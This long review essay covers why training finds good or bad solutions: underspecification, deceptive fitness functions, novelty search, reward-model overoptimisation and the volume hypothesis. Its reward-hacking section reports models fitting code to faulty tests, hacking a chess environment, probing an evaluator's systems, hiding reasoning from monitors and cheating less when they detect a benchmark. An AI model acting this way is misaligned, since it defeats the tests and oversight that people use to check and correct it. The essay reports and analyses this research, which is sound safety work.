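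A small change to the example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the second feature is noise in 1% of the training and test data. A solution with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then has a test error of 0.02(w₂)², and its error when the feature is always noise is still 2(w₂)², so the two errors are perfectly correlated. But the solutions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) differ by only 0.005 in test error, compared with 0.5 when the feature is always noise. With a limited test set and other sources of error, the difference in test error could easily be too small to notice.

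The 1% of unusual examples also pushes training toward (1, 0), but only weakly. The curvature of the loss is about 200 times smaller along the line than across it, so gradient descent reaches the line quickly but takes about 200 times as long to move along it to the best solution. A run that stops when the loss seems to have levelled off could still end up close to (0.5, 0.5).

This suggests that test accuracy is useful for comparing models that differ a lot and much less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal scores. The evidence mostly fits this view. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together from ResNet-50 to BiT. Among copies of the same model, the correlation was weak for degraded images and for HANS, although it was 0.47 for BiT on ObjectNet. The relationship also depends on the kind of shift. HANS is hard because its designers chose sentences on which a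 rule that usually works gives the wrong answer, so a model that follows the rule more closely can do better on ordinary sentences and worse on HANS.

The pattern may also fail when the other measure is not accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well ResNet-50 networks, trained in many different ways, detect images that belong to none of the categories they know. Among networks up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.19%, the more accurate ones tended to be better at this, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that point the correlation was −0.08, so further gains in accuracy brought no improvement in detection on average, though the correlation is too weak to show that they did much harm.

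### What stress tests can rule out

If ordinary test scores can't separate the candidate models, one remedy is to add tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. The first measures performance separately for different groups, such as patients with different skin types. The second uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred photographs. The third changes a single detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

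A stress test can show that a particular model is unsuitable. If a model does badly on images from a hospital's own cameras, the hospital has a good reason not to use it, whatever its score elsewhere. Stress tests can also help choose between models that tie on the ordinary test. In the two-feature example, a test in which the second feature is noise shows that (1, 0) is the best solution.

Passing a stress test is much weaker evidence about failures the test doesn't cover. If a third feature also equals the target in training, every solution with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 has zero loss. A test that replaces the second feature with noise rules out solutions that use that feature, but every solution with w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₃ = 1 still passes. These solutions have an error of 2(w₃)² if the third feature later also becomes noise. More interchangeable features require more tests, and someone has to think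 of each one.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI and found that results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, except when the tests were meant to probe the same behaviour. For example, a model that coped well with spelling errors was no more likely than the others to do well on HANS.

As D'Amour and colleagues point out, a stress test also measures only one trained model, so one result provides little evidence about the architecture or training method. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed would have to test it again. Testing is still necessary when several copies agree, since Dake and colleagues' networks agreed closely on the validation data but recommended bad settings.

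A theoretical result suggests that no fixed set of tests could be complete. D'Amour and colleagues analysed wide networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Two such networks with different random weights have the same test error, but for either one, some small shift of all the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. The harmful shift depends on the random weights, so nobody could include it in a test written before training. The shift is a worst case chosen with full knowledge of the network, so the result does not show that one like it is likely to occur by chance.

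Developers can also look for alternatives directly. Teney and colleagues train several models together and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input. They also discourage the models from using patterns that would never occur in natural images. In the two-feature example, this would allow (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a pair, but not two models close to (0.5, 0.5). If models this different fit the data equally well, the task is underspecified. To choose between them, Teney and colleagues rely on data from the new conditions or on knowledge of the task.

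## The view that the score itself misleads the search

In the two-feature example, good and bad solutions tied on the score. Some researchers describe a worse problem, in which improving the score step by step leads towards a bad solution. Sometimes the best solution has the best score but small improvements lead elsewhere, so a more thorough search would help. In other cases the score is only a proxy and bad solutions score highest, as with the straight line fitted to four points, so a more thorough search makes the result worse.

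### Deceptive problems

The simplest examples come from evolutionary computation, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each a score called its fitness, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the fitter ones. In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is usually a string of 0s and 1s. One explanation for why these algorithms work is that short patterns of bits with good average scores combine into better and better strings. In 1987, David Goldberg called a problem deceptive if combining the best short patterns does not lead to the best string. *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* later extended his analysis to account for how altering and combining strings can break up good patterns.

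A standard example is the four-bit trap function, whose score depends only on how many ones a string contains. Steepest hill-climbing makes the single-bit flip that raises the score most, and stops when no flip raises it.

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Score | Where hill-climbing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1111 |
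| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1111 |

From a string with two ones, removing a one raises the score to 2 and adding a one lowers it to 0, so the search moves towards 0000. A single flip can reach 1111 only from a string with three ones. The search therefore ends at 0000 from 11 of the 16 strings. 0000 has the second-best score but differs from the best string, 1111, in every bit.

The trap is also deceptive in Goldberg's sense. Strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, compared with 1.125 for those that begin with 1. The averages are 2 for 00 and 1.25 for 11, and 2.5 for 000 and 2 for 111. The averages are the same for any other positions in the string, so an algorithm that combines the patterns with the best averages also arrives at 0000.

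*Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) joins several short deceptive functions to make longer test problems. Joining ten four-bit traps gives a 40-bit problem. Hill-climbing has a 5/16 chance of solving each trap and must solve all ten, so it succeeds from about one random start in 113,000. A run that fails on all ten still scores 30 out of 40, which might look respectable to someone who didn't know the maximum.

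Researchers built these functions to be deceptive, so they are not evidence of how common deception is. Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. Others thought the field was focusing too much on deception. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* identifies several independent sources of difficulty and argues that a theory based on deception alone would miss the rest.

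### Searching for novelty

If the score misleads the search, one option is to ignore it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried this with a simulated robot in two mazes. An evolutionary algorithm produced small neural networks to steer the robot, and the usual fitness score was how close to the goal the robot finished. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could score well by driving into one. In the harder maze, the robot had to go through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

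Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a network for doing something that earlier networks did not. It describes each robot's behaviour by its final position, and measures novelty as the average distance to the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. It uses the goal only to stop the run when a robot reaches it. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with random scores. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

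| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while search guided by the usual score needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, the usual score guided the search no better than random numbers did. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for distance.

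Novelty search seems to cope much better with a detailed description of behaviour than with an endless supply of new behaviours that are easy to reach. Lehman and Stanley tested whether it scales badly when a complicated task allows a huge number of different behaviours. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each attempt, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two, and this did not significantly slow the search. But removing two outer walls reduced the success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100, because a robot could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it.

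Novelty search needs a well-chosen description of behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because places at the same distance counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of the goal. Dividing the maze into a coarse four-by-four grid did much less harm, although the search took about three times as long.

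The ten joined traps show how much the choice of description can help novelty search. If the search describes a string by its number of ones, there are only 41 possible behaviours, and the best string, all ones, is the only string with its behaviour. If the best string were instead a particular mixture of twenty 0s and twenty 1s, about 138 billion strings would have the same description, and once the search had found one of them, it would not treat the others as new. Choosing a good description can therefore take much of the same knowledge as designing a good score.

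*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the stronger claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its gradient will be. This is hard to reconcile with language models, which have gained a very wide range of abilities from training that begins with a simple score, the loss on the next word. The maze results are good evidence that a reasonable-looking score can be useless for search, but they don't show that this is normal for ambitious tasks.

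### Proxies under pressure

In the trap and the maze, the best solution still has the highest score, but it may not when the score is a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Language models are a well-studied case. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

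Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, points out that some features, such as emojis, are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose the true quality of an answer with k emojis is 4k − k², and the training data contain only answers with no emojis or one. A reward of 3k matches the true quality of both. Going from one emoji to two raises the true quality from 3 to 4, so training to maximize this reward helps at first. At four emojis the true quality is back to zero, and at ten it is −60, although the reward has risen to 30.

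Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

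They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

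In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how fast the score improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the improvement fades. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best n is about 150, and the whole gain disappears only when n reaches about 24 million. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

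Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the results were known.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from proxies that stop working on answers unlike those in their training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, for example, because this was true of all the answers it saw.

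The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is not a person, and people's judgements are themselves a proxy for what they want. Dragan describes an assistant that can't get a table at a full restaurant, so it replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. Dragan also describes a study in which training made human evaluators rate a model more highly while its real performance got worse. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

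### Language models that earn reward without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where automated tests provide the score. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one test in five contradicts the instructions. In one task, a function has to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one test passes only if the function rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A correct function passes four tests, and one with an exception for that phrase passes all five. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often change correct programs to fit faulty tests.

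Palisade Research had models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The instruction was only to win, so o3 arguably did what it was told.

That excuse doesn't apply when the rules forbid the shortcut. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without going outside a defined area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try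 to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the models meant to deceive anyone.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the solutions and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui also counts some searches through installed software, which a programmer might make for honest reasons, so the results probably overstate the problem somewhat.

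Hacking can also distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

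None of these tests shows directly that training caused the behaviour. Gui plausibly suggests that models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them, but the study did not train any models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives better evidence of cause. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures, which the company traces partly to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that had unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains that OpenAI then trained later models on some of the resulting text, which spread the habit. OpenAI eventually instructed GPT-5.5's coding tool not to mention goblins unless they were relevant, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. The habit was harmless, but it shows that a reward can produce behaviour that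 nobody wanted or noticed at first.

Rogero's report, published by the advocacy and research institute MIRI, collects other evidence from 2025 and 2026:

- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found a known solution instead of working one out.
- In tests that METR published in 2025, a model hacked 80% of the time with the original instructions and 70% when told not to reward hack. Asking it to use only the methods that the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.
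- OpenAI and Apollo Research studied o3 at different stages of training, in cases where the user's wishes and the grader's preferences conflicted. It favoured the grader more as training went on.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites benchmarks that point in both directions, and AISI found no clear trend.

The newest models seem to hack much less, at least in tests. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a large gap makes it hard to argue that reward hacking is unavoidable when training on proxies.

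However, low cheating rates in tests may overstate the improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On a different task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate is itself a proxy that models can satisfy without becoming equally honest elsewhere.

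### Better proxies

The most direct remedy is a more accurate score. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score and delayed its fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger language models were not noticeably more prone to over-optimisation, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

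More data has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range of M, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. A formula based on log M, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

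Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test the prediction.

In programming, hidden tests are a simple and effective improvement. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs by a model trained with reinforcement learning and found signs of hacking in 60, most of which contained memorised example inputs and outputs. Of the 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other one also contained a correct solution. But hidden tests catch only wrong answers, not whether a model worked out a correct program or found it somewhere, which is what worried Cursor and Gui. Blocking access to known answers helps, although Rogero notes that when the Qwen Team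 at Alibaba blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, models tried to get around the block with other commands.

Dragan suggests tracking uncertainty about the reward. In the emoji example, the formulas 3k and 4k − k² both fit the data, so a cautious system would not assume that ten emojis are better than one. Tracking uncertainty wouldn't help if the feedback were consistently wrong, as it is when users approve of a reservation without knowing how the assistant got it.

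### Limits on how far the model can move

Since the true score rises before it falls, developers can also limit how far training takes the model from its starting point, usually by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

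In practice there is no gold score to watch, so it is hard to know where to stop. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for this. They proved that in a simplified model, the average gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further can't increase this maximum. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7. Their experiments mainly tested the effect of the amount of data, and used the gold score to find the best stopping point, so they are weaker evidence that the rule would find that point without the gold score.

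KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. They also note that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially. For instance, if a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its answers, training that makes it do so every time, with no other change, produces a KL divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-n sampling at n = 1,000 produces more than that. A limit loose enough to allow much useful learning may therefore also allow the shortcut.

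### Several measures at once

A solution that exploits one measure may do badly on another, so combining measures should make them harder to exploit. Researchers in evolutionary computation have long used searches with several objectives, hoping that progress on one will continue when another is stuck. Lehman and Stanley note that these searches are still subject to deception and that extra objectives can make a problem harder.

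Results for reward models are similar. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Shared mistakes would explain this. For example, five reward models trained on the same answers, none containing more than one emoji, could all learn that more emojis are better. Correcting for a known weakness may not help much either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

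Developers can also use a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. But Rogero reports that when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to hide their reasoning while still hacking. Keeping the monitor out of training removes that incentive, though the reasoning may still not reveal hacking. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI instead relies on a second model that reviews every action and on people who check the records, and warns that both may become less effective as models improve.

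## Whether the volume of good solutions or the training method explains good results

There are two main explanations for why ordinary training tends to find good solutions among the many that fit the training data. One is that good solutions fill far more of parameter space than bad ones, so almost any search that fits the data will find one. The other is that gradient descent favours good solutions even where they are rare. Experiments on small networks suggest that both are partly right, and that how much each contributes depends on the network and the amount of data.

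### The size of a basin

To measure a basin, start at a minimum, move in a straight line in a random direction and record the distance r at which the loss passes some cutoff. Huang and colleagues did this for ordinary minima and for the poisoned ones they had made by rewarding wrong answers on extra images. They used a cutoff of 0.1 and 3,000 random directions. For a network with n parameters, the volume is:

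V = ωₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

Here ωₙ = π^(n/2)/Γ(1 + n/2) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two parameters, the formula gives π times the average of r², which is the area of the region.

A basin's volume scales with its width raised to the power of the number of parameters, so small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 parameters. If one basin of such a network is 10% wider than another in every direction, its volume is 1.1^269,722, or about 10^11,164, times as large.

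On SVHN, the basins around good minima were larger than those around bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues concluded that training would almost never find a bad minimum by chance. But in a network with 269,722 parameters, a difference in width of only about 9% is enough to produce that gap. A 1% error in the measured widths would change the estimated volume by more than 1,100 orders of magnitude.

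Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the method also tends to underestimate volumes. The average of rⁿ depends almost entirely on the few directions in which the basin extends furthest, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions extends 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. Its true volume is 10^500 times that of the unit ball. A typical random direction mixes long and short axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the basin's edge to about 1.41 units, which gives a volume of about 10^148 unit balls. Averaging a few thousand directions recovers only a small part of the difference.

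Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting the average for the uneven sampling. In large networks, they find these directions using the squared gradients that the Adam optimiser records for each weight. An estimate of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of k, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the more accurate. Their method raised the estimates substantially, but they do not know how close the new estimates are to the true volume.

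They also measured a slightly different region, where the network's outputs stay close to those of the trained network. Some of these regions have infinite volume, because a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every image can take any value. So they weighted each point by the probability of drawing it as a starting point, which gives the chance of sampling such a network at random. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, that chance was about one in 10^360,000,000.

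Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned an image network with 3.4 million parameters, and it ended with a smaller volume than an ordinary network under both the old and the new method. This supports Huang and colleagues' finding, but both volumes are probably underestimates, possibly by different amounts. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its loss on validation images began to diverge.

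Huang and colleagues left open how to define volume when different weights give the same function. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. But if the first of these layers has 1,000 more weights than the second, the basin's measured volume becomes 10^1,000 times larger. Weighting the volume by the distribution of initial weights makes very large weights count for less, but the measured volume then depends on the choice of distribution.

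### Two claims with one name

Researchers use "volume hypothesis" for two claims: that a good minimum has a larger basin than a bad one, and that most of the weights that fit the training data also generalise well. The first does not imply the second, because bad basins could be smaller but far more numerous. If each bad basin were 10^10,000 times smaller than a good one, but there were 10^12,000 times as many, nearly all the weights that fit the training data would generalise badly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) draws this distinction and tests the second claim.

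One of the two claims can hold without the other in the binary perceptron, a single unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes research showing that some of its solutions lie in dense clusters, surrounded by many other solutions, and generalise much better than typical ones. These clusters are rare, so a randomly chosen solution will probably lie outside them, but learning algorithms can still find them. A solution's surroundings therefore help predict how well it generalises, even though most solutions generalise less well than those in the clusters. Similar results exist for networks with one or two layers and continuous weights.

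To connect volume to training, Scherlis and Belrose compare a region of good fits with a region of bad ones. The odds of training ending in the good region are the product of two ratios:

(volume of good fits ÷ volume of bad fits) × (average density in the good region ÷ average density in the bad region)

The density measures how much more likely training is to end at a point than random sampling is to draw it. Suppose good fits make up 1% of the volume of all fits, but training ends at a good fit 99% of the time. The good-to-bad volume ratio is 1/99 and the odds of a good fit are 99 to 1, so the good-to-bad density ratio must be 9,801. The training method would then explain the good results. If good fits made up 99% of the volume, a density ratio of 1 would give the same odds.

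Under the strongest volume hypothesis, the density ratio is 1 whenever the training losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because SGD's random movements tend to be larger in steeper directions. They find it more plausible that volume determines which basin training reaches, but not where in the basin it ends. Another version requires only that the volume ratio have a bigger effect than the density ratio.

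Volume may also matter because it affects how SGD moves the weights. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the loss dominates early in training and pulls the weights into a low-loss basin. Later, SGD's noise tends to push the weights away from regions with less low-loss volume. This could keep a network from drifting into solutions that overfit, even when a low-loss path leads to them. If so, good results depend on both the volume of good solutions and the training method, since a method without noise would not produce this push.

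### Drawing weights until they fit

Guess and check is the most direct test of the second claim. The procedure draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and tries again if it doesn't. The first weights to pass are a random sample from all the weights that fit the training data, so the procedure itself doesn't favour weights that generalise.

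In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues found that guess and check and pattern search both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. Pattern search changes the weights step by step without computing gradients. The researchers concluded that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions is not needed to explain good generalisation. Pattern search is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis than guess and check, because a step-by-step search may have its own bias.

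Guess and check is only practical for tiny data sets. If a random network's answers were independent and every class were equally likely, one draw in 65,536 would fit 16 examples from two classes, and one in about 4.3 billion would fit 32. For 600 examples from ten classes, the chance would be one in 10^600. Real networks' answers don't meet these assumptions, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

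In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the test with at most 32 training examples and came to a different conclusion. In one experiment, they trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image network, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples. When they drew the starting weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

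Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss and its gradients are already tiny and training almost stops. Rescaling the weights doesn't change these networks' classifications, so the size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, and the earlier comparison therefore put SGD at a disadvantage.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training example correctly, but further training nearly always improved their test accuracy, with results similar to those from an ordinary start. This is strong evidence that the best solutions were a small fraction of the perfect fits in this setting. Still, random fits classified 82.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the improvement over chance did not depend on SGD.

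Part of the disagreement is about how to compare networks that fit the data equally well. Scaling up the weights is enough to lower the cross-entropy of a ReLU network that makes no training errors, so raw loss is a poor basis for comparison. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of the overall sizes of its weight matrices. Among networks with similar losses after this adjustment, wider ones found by guess and check generalised better. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, which relates more closely to how far examples lie from the decision boundary. After this adjustment, wider networks generalised worse at the same loss.

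Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no adjustment. Widening a network improved SGD's results but hardly changed those of guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made the results of guess and check worse, and SGD's results either stayed level or got worse too. They attribute this effect of depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

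### Measuring volume with more data

Physicists can estimate volumes too small to find by random sampling, using methods such as the Wang–Landau algorithm. It makes small random changes to the weights and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It always accepts a move to a combination estimated to be rarer, but accepts a move to one estimated to be 1,000 times more common only about once in 1,000 tries. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. When the search visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative volumes.

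*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used this algorithm on networks with at most 258 parameters, trained to separate two arms of a spiral from 40 points. At the same training loss, typical weights averaged between 83% and 87% test accuracy, while networks trained with Adam averaged between 71% and 78%. Training therefore found worse solutions than random sampling would have. Longer training narrowed the difference a little. The difference may be partly because the sampled weights were confined to a fixed range, while the trained weights were not.

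*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to four tasks, using a more efficient method based on simulations of moving particles. Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the volume of parameter space with each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common solutions generally did better on the test than those that SGD and similar methods reached. They call this the high-entropy advantage, because entropy here is the logarithm of volume. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one of the examples when the network was wide enough. This limits how far the result applies in practice, where people mostly use wide networks.

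A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), suggests that typical solutions may also be more robust. Networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise new, noisy data. Those sampled according to volume kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. The task is simple, and other training methods might do better than AdamW.

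### How the gap changes with more data

Guess-and-check experiments had suggested that SGD explains good results, while volume estimates had suggested that typical solutions are already good. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and that Yang and colleagues had used larger ones. In June 2026, they reported an experiment with training sets between these sizes, containing 30, 300 or 600 examples from ten classes.

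They used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm in which several searches run in parallel and exchange weights. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 to make the counting feasible. Their base network had 75,958 such weights, so there were about 10^22,866 possible settings. A deeper version had 76,282 weights and a wider one had 151,862. Each step flipped three to nine weights, then tested the network on the whole training set and 10,000 test images. The longest run took 645 hours.

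Most of the settings that fit the training data perfectly had nearly the same test accuracy, so one picked at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that value. The table compares this value with the accuracy of trained networks, using the base network on MNIST.

| Training examples | Random fit | Gradient descent | SGD | Gap to gradient descent | Gap to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
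| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 points | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 points | 6.7 points |

The researchers tested all three networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In all 12 comparisons, the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, although in four it grew between 300 and 600. Test accuracy also became more concentrated around its most common value as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

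Some narrowing is almost inevitable, because more data leave less room for fits to differ. For example, a classifier might label a number positive if it lies above a threshold. If there is a gap of width g between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, any threshold in the gap fits the data. If the true boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, a threshold chosen uniformly at random from the gap misses it by g/3 on average, and one in the middle misses it by g/4. More examples shrink g, and with it the difference between the two methods, but the random threshold's average error remains a third larger.

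In Pakman and colleagues' results, random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Measured from the 10% accuracy that guessing would give, however, random fits achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement with 30 examples and 83% with 600. There is therefore good evidence that volume explains more of the total improvement as data grow, but weak evidence that the training method stops mattering.

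The amount of data also cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement. Zhang's spiral had only 40 training points, close to Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32, but typical weights did better than trained ones. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment, random fits never did better than trained networks, even with 600 examples. The studies also differ in network size, the range of allowed weights and how well the networks were trained. Peleg and Hein showed that a poor choice of starting weights can be enough to hide SGD's advantage.

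Binary weights are another reason for doubt. Gradient descent cannot move smoothly between −1 and +1, so Pakman and colleagues had to use a training method adapted to such weights. They say their networks differ from ordinary ones and were not meant to model modern large-scale training directly.
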